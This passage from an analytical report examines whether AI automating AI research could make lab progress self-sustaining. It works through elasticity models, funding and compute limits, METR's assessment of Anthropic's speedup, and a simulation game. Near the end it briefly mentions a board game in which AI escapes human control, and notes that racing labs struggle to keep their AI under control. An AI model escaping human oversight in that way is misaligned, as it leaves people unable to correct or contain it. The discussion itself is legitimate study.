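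Lab revenue has grown that fast. Cunningham and colleagues say it usually grows about threefold a year. A forum post, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue grew by 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800%. These figures don't measure the elasticity of revenue with respect to capabilities, because some customers would have signed up even if the models had stopped improving.

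The effect on GDP is much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

A lab also doesn't have to wait for revenue to buy chips, because investors can pay for them years before customers do. Most of a lab's budget comes from investors, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating *Y* as the money a lab can spend, whatever the source. Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut after reporting a net loss of $104 billion in nine months, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). But investors base their funding on what they expect, so a better model might not raise a lab's budget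 if they had expected an even better one.

### Feedback through several stocks

The earlier method of adding up the paths from algorithms back to discovery works only if algorithmic efficiency is the only thing that accumulates. Now chips and data accumulate too, and each stock affects how fast the others grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for networks of interacting stocks like this one.

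Their method starts with a table, or matrix, of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage change in additions to one stock when that stock or another grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues' version has five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experimental compute and inference compute, which here runs the automated researchers.

For an invented lab, use these elasticities:

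- Self-feedback is 0.2.
- Discovery responds to AI capabilities with an elasticity of 0.4, and to experimental and inference compute with a combined 0.6.
- Capabilities respond to algorithms with an elasticity of 1, and to training compute and data with a combined 0.8.
- The budget responds to capabilities with an elasticity of 0.3.

If everything the lab buys grows in step, the five stocks reduce to two:

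| A 1% increase in | Effect on the rate of discovery | Effect on the rate of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.60% | 0.30% |
| Chips and data | 0.92% | 0.24% |

The 0.92%, for instance, is 0.6% from having more compute for research, plus 0.4 × 0.8% from having more capable AI.

Whether progress accelerates depends on the matrix's entries together, because the stocks feed each other. One combination of increases speeds up the stocks' growth in the same proportions. Here it is 1% more algorithmic efficiency with about 0.41% more chips and data, which speeds up discovery by 0.975% and buying by 0.40%. Both responses are 0.975 times the increases that caused them, and this factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. Like the total for a single stock, it has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, so this lab's growth slows down.

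### The condition with money included

Cunningham and colleagues show that their five-stock matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 when three terms add up to more than 1:

- core feedback loop: ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) / [1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)]
- money for training compute and data: ε(*Y*, *C*) × [ε(*C*, *T*) + ε(*C*, *D*)]
- money for research compute: ε(*C*, *A*) × ε(*Y*, *C*) × [ε(*Ȧ*, *E*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *K*)] / [1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)]

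The core term comes from rearranging the old condition. Self-feedback plus the core loop exceeds 1 exactly when the core loop divided by (1 minus self-feedback) exceeds 1. If capabilities bring in no extra money, ε(*Y*, *C*) is zero and only the core term is left.

The results for the invented lab depend on how strongly its budget responds to better AI:

| Term | Budget elasticity 0.3 | Budget elasticity 0.4 |
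|---|---|---|
| Core feedback loop | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Money for training compute and data | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Money for research compute | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.965 | 1.12 |

In both columns, the core loop alone has only half the strength needed for progress to accelerate. On a fixed budget, this lab's progress would slow down. With money included, progress accelerates if a 1% increase in AI capability raises the budget by more than about 0.32%. The sums differ from the eigenvalues, which are 0.975 and 1.083, but both measures always cross 1 at the same point.

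The formula assumes that self-feedback is below 1, as it seems to be in practice, and that the term for training compute and data is also below 1. If that term were above 1, the loop of earning money, training a bigger model and earning more would be enough without any algorithmic research. With the elasticities above, this would require a budget elasticity over 1.25.

The most doubtful assumption is that 1% more money adds 1% to the rate at which the lab acquires chips and data of every kind. If a shortage cuts this to 0.8% and the budget elasticity is 0.4, the two money terms fall from 0.62 to about 0.50. This brings the sum just below 1, which ends the acceleration.

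Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated this condition. It requires five more elasticities than the core loop does, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower anyway.

### AI that costs less to run

A lab can get more automated researchers without spending more if it makes them cheaper to run. If AI finds a way to do the same work with half the inference compute, the lab can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

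In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate field of research. Call inference efficiency *I*. The lab's effective inference compute, *M*, is then *I* × *K*, where *K* is the raw computing power. More capable AI improves *I*, which increases *M*, and the extra automated researchers improve both the training algorithms and *I* itself. This adds another term to the core loop:

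ε(*Ȧ*, *M*) × ε(*İ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) / {[1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)] × [1 − ε(*İ*, *I*) − ε(*İ*, *M*)]}

*İ* is the rate of improvement in inference efficiency. The last bracket measures how far inference research is from accelerating by itself, so the term gets large when that distance is small.

Suppose half of the invented lab's 0.6 comes from inference compute, so ε(*Ȧ*, *M*) is 0.3, and inference research has the same elasticities as training research. The new term is 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.30. Adding the core loop's 0.50 gives 0.80, which isn't enough for the lab to accelerate on a fixed budget. If discovery in both fields responded to effective inference compute with an elasticity of 0.5, the sum would be 1.33 and the lab would accelerate without buying more chips.

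Cunningham and colleagues don't combine this loop with the economic one, but their method also works for the two together. If we use the 0.3 figure and assume that experimental compute helps both fields equally, the budget elasticity needed for acceleration falls from 0.32 to 0.10. So two loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration alone can cause it together. The real effect could be larger, since cheaper inference also lets a lab serve more customers with the same chips.

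Inference may improve quickly, because a lab can easily measure whether a change makes a model faster. It's less clear that running more automated researchers helps much with training algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's speedrun test gained little after spending the first few thousand dollars. If the elasticity ε(*Ȧ*, *M*) fell to zero, AI could keep getting cheaper to run at an accelerating rate while training research got no benefit. But Claude Fable 5's longer run of improvements suggests the elasticity may have risen since then.

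### Investors, electricity and chips

Labs rent much of their computing power from a few very large companies that are running short of cash. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expected it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Over the first nine months of that year, they spent $556.9 billion and their operations brought in $542.9 billion, according to a Xinhua analysis by 曹 (2026), *新闻分析丨美国AI巨头债务激增背后的经济隐忧*.

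The companies are filling the gap with loans, leases and joint ventures. In the short run this speeds up the loop, because the chips arrive before the revenue. But the companies have to repay their lenders, and if AI earns less than the lenders expected, the loop can run backward, with less money for chips and slower progress.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has warned that large technology companies invest in AI developers, which then spend the money on those companies' chips and computing services. An economist who used such deals to estimate the budget elasticity could easily overstate outside demand for better AI.

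Electricity is harder to secure than money. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion, and that the United States is on course to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032. By his figures for household use, that is enough electricity for about 155 million average American homes. Every campus needs a site and a grid connection, and local opposition can block either. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion of canceled projects over three years. At $41 billion a gigawatt, that is only about two gigawatts, so cancellations have barely reduced planned capacity so far, though at least 20 projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 alone.

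A single lab can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't until manufacturers make more. AI could help them do that. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the probability that each of three loops would sustain an acceleration by itself. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgments, and they assume that AI has already automated AI research. Chip production gets the highest probability, but it is presumably also the slowest loop because it requires building factories.

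### Could compute growth outrun the economy?

Van Nieuwerburgh's projected buildout would cost an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He calculates that this is a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms took. Spending that high can't keep growing much faster than GDP for long.

The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending would have to roughly triple every year to keep up that pace. If all AI investment tripled every year from 3.6% of GDP, it would reach 97% in three years. If spending stopped growing, compute would double about every two years rather than every six months.

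Cunningham and colleagues list this possibility, that "we 'run out of GDP'," among the best evidence against an acceleration. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has a transformative commercial success by then. After such a slowdown, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of such a slowdown using OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030. It assumes that the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete stays proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, each doubling of task length takes twice as long. This is sensible if algorithmic progress depends on ever more compute. But with a strong core loop or inference loop, task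 length would grow faster than the paper assumes, because the lab would find better algorithms faster without buying more chips.

AI could also remove the limit by making the whole economy grow faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that this requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. In their model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. They find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward that threshold as automating one in final goods production. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

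The 13% figure leaves out weak links, which Davidson and colleagues think matter in reality. With weak links, growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Even without them, an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach infinity.

Their model implies there should be some warning. Automating about 8% of tasks, well below the explosive threshold, would already double the economy's steady growth rate. Building data centers also raises GDP, so a forecaster looking for this sign would have to exclude that spending. Goldman Sachs, for instance, expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2027, whether or not the AI makes anyone more productive.

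## What the measured values say about real laboratories

The worked examples so far used invented numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also put estimates from real labs into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They tentatively conclude that AI research doesn't meet it yet, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, call this calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in their note for METR, but it shows which numbers determine whether the condition is met.

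### The 15% threshold

The calibration treats human researchers, automated researchers and experimental compute as parts of a single quantity, R&D effort, *R*. This assumes that all three affect discovery in the same way once they are converted into effort, so the history of labs staffed by people can help predict what AI will do. The condition becomes

return to R&D × ε(*R*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

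where the return to R&D is ε(*Ȧ*, *R*) / [1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)]. This is the core feedback loop divided by 1 minus self-feedback, as before, but with research effort as a separate step between capabilities and discovery.

If algorithms have been improving at a steady rate, the return to R&D equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

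For the last term, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define *C* as *e* raised to the ECI score, so a one-point gain raises log *C* by 1. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with three times as much compute score about 7 points higher, which makes the elasticity of *C* with respect to compute about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms are worth as much as more compute, so ε(*C*, *A*) is also 6.5.

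The middle term, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, is the one for which they have almost no evidence. So they work out how large it would have to be:

ε(*R*, *C*) > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To meet the condition, each ECI point must raise R&D effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met it if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

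For example, a lab might have tripled its research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips, and tripled its algorithmic efficiency each year as a result. The efficiency gain adds about 7 ECI points. If AI that is 7 points more capable can triple research effort again, the lab can keep up its pace without adding staff or chips. Growth of 15% per point, compounded continuously over 7 points, nearly triples effort.

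Cunningham and colleagues then estimate what AI has actually added. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't conclusively show that AI helped engineers at all, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to

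ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

### Where the inputs come from

The threefold figure for algorithms covers only pretraining and dates from 2024. The ECI scores finished models, which also benefit from post-training, so an estimate for the whole process would fit better. Cunningham and colleagues list two, a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year. They differ so much partly because there is little reliable data on how much compute labs have used to train their models since 2024. Gundlach's team gives a lower figure of 2.5-fold a year for large pretraining runs.

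The figure for effort combines growth in staff and experimental compute. Total staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The calibration uses the top of that range, although the count includes salespeople and lawyers. For experimental compute, it uses an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but a lab's experimental compute could grow faster or slower. The calibration leaves out the growth of automated research because nobody outside the labs knows how much they spend on it.

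Cunningham and colleagues consider the elasticity of 6.5 the best measured of the three terms, but it is based on the assumption that algorithms help equally at every scale of training, which past progress contradicts. Newer models also tend to use both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from algorithms. If the true elasticity were 4, the threshold would be 25%.

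The fourfold uplift is the least reliable number. It comes from a survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises questions about what respondents were asked and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) similarly criticized a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report as small and badly framed. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to estimate this kind of effect accurately. Its early 2026 survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, gave a range of 1.4 to 2 times.

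The calculation also mixes two models, because the 16 points end at Opus 4.8 but the survey was about Mythos Preview. Even if engineers are four times as productive, research effort hasn't quadrupled, because the lab still runs its experiments on about the same number of chips. By one estimate, researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, quadrupling labor raises effort by only 59%.

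Counts of code are also inconclusive. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, under every standard economic model he tried. His argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. The assumption seems doubtful, because AI can produce code so easily that there is little reason to keep it short.

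### What happens when the numbers change

Cunningham and colleagues don't publish a sensitivity check. The arithmetic below is this report's own, and it uses their formula, changing one or two inputs at a time.

| Assumptions | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% | No |
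| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Effort only doubles each year | 10% | 9% | No |
| Effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | No |
| Uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% | No |
| Uplift is fourfold, but only for labor, with a weight of one third | 15% | 3% | No |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, uplift is twofold | 7% | 4% | No |

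The answer changes from no to yes if algorithms improve more than about sevenfold a year, which is within the range of published estimates. So the calibration can't rule out that labs have already met the condition. But the most optimistic row combines a recent, high estimate of algorithmic progress with an older, lower estimate of growth in effort. If effort growth has also sped up, say to fivefold a year, the threshold rises back to 11% and the 9% figure again falls short. Most of the corrections to the fourfold uplift would also lower the estimated gain.

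Faster growth in effort makes the condition harder to meet because effort is the input that produces better algorithms. If a lab needed a fivefold increase in effort to triple its efficiency, each unit of effort contributed less than if a threefold increase had been enough. AI would therefore have to add more effort to produce the same acceleration.

This reasoning can mislead when effort has only just started growing faster, because the ratio of growth rates equals the return to R&D only when algorithmic progress is steady. Algorithmic progress takes time to catch up with a sudden increase in effort, so the ratio is temporarily too low and the threshold it implies is too high. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return under these conditions among their future projects.

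The 9% figure is also an average over all 16 points, which can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points added 3% each because early coding agents made many mistakes. Research effort would have risen by about a third, and the last six points would have to add about 18% each to reach fourfold. The average would still be 9%, but the newest models would be past the 15% threshold.

The capability gains themselves came unevenly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, rose from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 87 for Mythos Preview, which was announced two months later. It converts the jump in ECI between the two models to get this estimate. An AI that can work for two weeks unaided might help researchers in ways that a series of smaller gains didn't. But even if uplift rose a lot, the rise per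 ECI point could still be small, because ECI rose a lot too.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence came in November 2026, after the paper. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, to find out whether its progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage.

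Anthropic invited METR to do this, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, but it got free use of Anthropic's models. It also depends on AI companies for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

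That estimate depends on how the scores are analyzed, and other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If models from all developers are included, the speedup is only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

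METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is much less sure how the acceleration began, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, since a lab's best evidence of fast research probably includes details of the research. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

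In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, which makes "not yet by a factor of 2" technically correct but not very informative.

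The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." The company meets this threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

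### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the hidden evidence.

Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. She estimates two to three times as fast, after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. Research also takes experiments as well as labor. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, labor has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements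 sooner, so the labor uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks it would need to be about tenfold after several months.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her estimate could easily have been 5 or 20, and the staff's reports have the same problems as the earlier survey. Her second step also depends heavily on how well labor can substitute for experiments. If the two were strong complements, no amount of extra labor could triple research effort with a fixed number of experiments. So METR's finding, if it is right and AI labor is the cause, is some evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck.

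A twelvefold increase over 16 ECI points would just meet the 15% threshold. But the internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, so the increase came over more than 16 points. The increase also applies only to labor, which is just part of research effort.

### Could something else explain the speedup?

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), has a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents weren't good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

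This fits Epoch AI's finding that three of four measures of AI capabilities had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. It would also help explain why the estimate from METR drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI's earlier speedup would then be part of the baseline. METR also agrees that something other than AI probably helped start the acceleration.

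The disagreement is about what has kept it going. METR says AI has, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons. Without them, nostalgebraist's explanation seems hard to dismiss, though it doesn't explain why so many Anthropic staff believe AI has transformed their work.

Another possibility is that progress jumped once. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the scores well, but a jump alone doesn't. Mowshowitz points out that the case for a jump alone was stronger when only public models were available, and that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. The scores cover too few models to reveal much about the exact shape of the curve.

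### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. But one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to extra compute and organizational investment.

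Google's case is a counterexample to the idea that a lab's progress must accelerate once AI writes its code. AI may still have helped by making up for improvements getting harder to find. Google may also have used AI less effectively than Anthropic, or measured progress differently.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded more enthusiastic. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He could be right without contradicting the October report, since AI's help can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before. But I give the index more weight than the interview, because the index at least measures the rate of progress.

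In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning running AI models that write code for its own staff, had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications for the lab's research.

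Cunningham and colleagues have a second way to estimate the missing elasticity that shows why the size of the share matters. Suppose a lab's automated research labor is *C*^γ × *K*, where *K* is inference compute and γ measures how much better models can replace more copies. If the lab spends its money efficiently, then

ε(*R*, *C*) = γ × (inference's share of R&D spending)

Older estimates imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one ECI point is equivalent to about 15% to 30% more copies. If γ is 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half its R&D budget on automated researchers to reach the 15% threshold. If γ is 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. But these values of γ combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and both studies predate today's agents.

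OpenAI's hundredfold increase in inference therefore brings the lab closer to the threshold, because a larger share of inference makes research effort respond more to better AI. But the increase also raises the threshold, because it makes effort grow faster. For example, suppose inference is 10% of R&D spending and grew a hundredfold in a year, while everything else tripled. Effort then grew about 4.3-fold, which raises the threshold from 15% to 20%. That may be too high if the gains from the new inference haven't arrived yet.

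### Why an AI-caused speedup may not be self-sustaining

Even if METR is right about everything and AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company might still be well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

If a lab's feedback loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself, a 1% improvement in the lab's algorithms makes its AI better at research, which leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the lab keeps adding people and chips at its old rate, its algorithms will eventually improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help. But if it stops adding them, the improvement will slow.

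With the 9% figure from the calibration, the loop has 56% of the strength it needs to reach the threshold, and the same sum gives progress about 2.3 times as fast. METR measured capabilities rather than algorithms, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, AI could easily make a lab twice as fast while the loop stays below the threshold.

Anthropic's staff and computing power both kept growing while METR was measuring. METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, which rules out one outside cause. But acceleration only counts as self-sustaining if outside inputs don't grow at all. No lab will stop buying chips for a year to test this, so the practical alternative is to estimate how much of the growth came from each outside input and subtract it.

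A single doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress doesn't show whether the feedback is above the threshold, so later measurements would also help. If progress settles at twice the old rate, the feedback is strong but probably below the threshold. Much better evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would be a rate that keeps rising by more than the growth of staff and compute can explain. In August 2025, well before METR's assessment, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines algorithms and training compute, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

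### What labs could publish

Labs already have much of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues include a wish list of measurements that companies could share without giving away their methods:

- **Training compute since 2024**, including post-training. This would help show whether algorithms are improving threefold or tenfold a year, which on its own can reverse the calibration's answer.
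- **R&D spending on people, experiments and inference**, and how each has changed. There is no public data at all on inference spending for research.
- **Research staff by seniority and role**, so that outsiders don't have to use total headcount.
- **Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training**, to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute.
- **Performance of AI agents on real training problems**, compared with people alone and with people using AI, at different levels of spending.
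- **The share of technical advances that AI produced.**

Existing estimates of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 differ widely. The news report that Whitfill and Wu relied on put its research compute at a third of its training compute. Another estimate is that 90% of its R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of research, but a lab could clear it up by publishing a table of its compute spending.

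Spending data wouldn't be enough to show how much each ECI point adds to research, so Cunningham and colleagues want a randomized trial that measures what researchers gain from a more capable model. METR's small pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 had roughly the right design. It found a speedup of about 1.8-fold, which is less than 15% per point if the two models are more than about four ECI points apart. A lab could run a larger version on its own research each time it finished a new model, giving the model to some teams a few weeks before the others. Repeated trials would show whether the gain per point was rising, which an average since February 2025 can't show.

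## What playing the model teaches and what it leaves out

Paradigm hopes the game and the explorer will make recursive self-improvement more intuitive. Clark thinks players can get a good feel for how the parts of AI research interact, and he calls better intuitions about the subject "of existential importance to us all." But neither offers evidence that players come away with better intuitions. The leaderboard counts players and runs but doesn't measure what players learned. The closest evidence comes from older experiments on how people misjudge growth and from studies of training with simulation games.

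### Misjudging growth

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend growing number series by intuition. People guessed far too low, and it wasn't unusual for two thirds of them to guess less than a tenth of the correct answer. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step, so it reaches about 22,000 after five more steps. Someone making this error would guess less than 2,200.

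Neither instruction about exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the guesses, so a short explanation may not fix the problem. A game might do better, because players find out within minutes how wrong their expectations were.

But players could also overcorrect and conclude that growth always beats expectations. They would then be badly wrong about the toy lab with a total of 0.8, which was already slowing down after one year but still looked almost the same as the labs with totals of 1 and 1.16.

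People also confuse a quantity with the rate at which it changes. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most shoppers entered, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest. The store is fullest when departures overtake arrivals, which may be well after arrivals peak. Many people assumed that the total must rise and fall with the flow into it. Trouble reading graphs and lack of motivation didn't explain the mistakes.

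The same mistake is easy to make about an AI lab. Suppose a lab adds 30 units of algorithmic efficiency in one year, 20 in the next and 10 in the year after that. Its rate of discovery has fallen by two thirds, but its algorithms have improved every year. A lab that halves its purchases of chips still has more chips each month as long as new ones arrive faster than old ones wear out. A simulation can show the difference if it plots the rate and the total side by side.

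### What people learn from simulation games

Traci Sitzmann combined the results of 65 samples, with 6,476 trainees in all, in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (2011). Trainees who used simulation games scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than other trainees on factual knowledge, 0.37 higher on practical skills, and 0.22 higher on how much they remembered later. These gains are modest. With an advantage of 0.28, the average player knew more than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if there were no difference.

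Even these figures are probably too high. Sitzmann found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

The players' confidence in their own ability rose by 0.52 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as their factual knowledge, so feeling that they understand recursive self-improvement isn't good evidence that they do. The players weren't necessarily overconfident, since they may have underestimated their ability before playing.

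Trainees learned less from games than from other teaching that kept them active, so someone who works through the paper's equations might learn more than someone who plays the game. Games helped more when they supplemented other teaching and when trainees could use them as often as they liked. That is a good reason to play RSI Simulator alongside the explorer, and to play it more than the two or three times that the average player on the leaderboard did.

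Paradigm could directly test what the game teaches by randomly assigning volunteers to the game, the explorer or a written summary, then asking them what would happen to labs with different settings. Players who had only memorized a winning strategy would do badly. A good chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations would require about 200 people in each group, or about 600 in total, while the whole leaderboard had 281 players.

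### Learning the wrong lesson

A game rewards players for learning how its designer set the numbers. Suppose a simulated lab has ten times as much research labor as compute, and the player finds that buying chips works much better than hiring. The player has learned that the designer made labor and compute complements. If they are substitutes in real labs, which Whitfill and Wu's estimates don't rule out, that strategy would be wrong for a real lab.

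Paradigm warns that it chose the game's settings to teach, but players may remember the winning strategy much longer than the warning. This risk is greatest for people who know little about AI research, who also have the most to learn from the game.

The goal can mislead players too. The leaderboard ranks them by how early they reach AGI, so a slower, safer strategy can only hurt their position. For example, if only the date counts, a strategy that reaches AGI in year six with a 10% chance of disaster will, whenever it succeeds, beat one that takes until year seven with a 1% chance. If the ranking also ignores failed runs, a player whose run ends in disaster loses only the time it takes to start again.

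It isn't clear whether disasters can happen in the game. Paradigm doesn't mention safety costs, accidents, regulation or rival labs in its release post, but the post leaves out most of the rules, so the game may still include some of these things.

A board game design in AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance (2024 April)* (2024) also includes rival labs, government control and AI that escapes human control. Its designer explains that labs in a race have trouble finding the time, money or compute to keep their AI under control and protect it from theft. An economic game like Paradigm's could make control and security a fourth thing to spend money on, with no benefit to the player's research speed. Players would then have to decide how much speed to give up, which they have no reason to consider under the current goal.

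### Two adjustable forecasting tools

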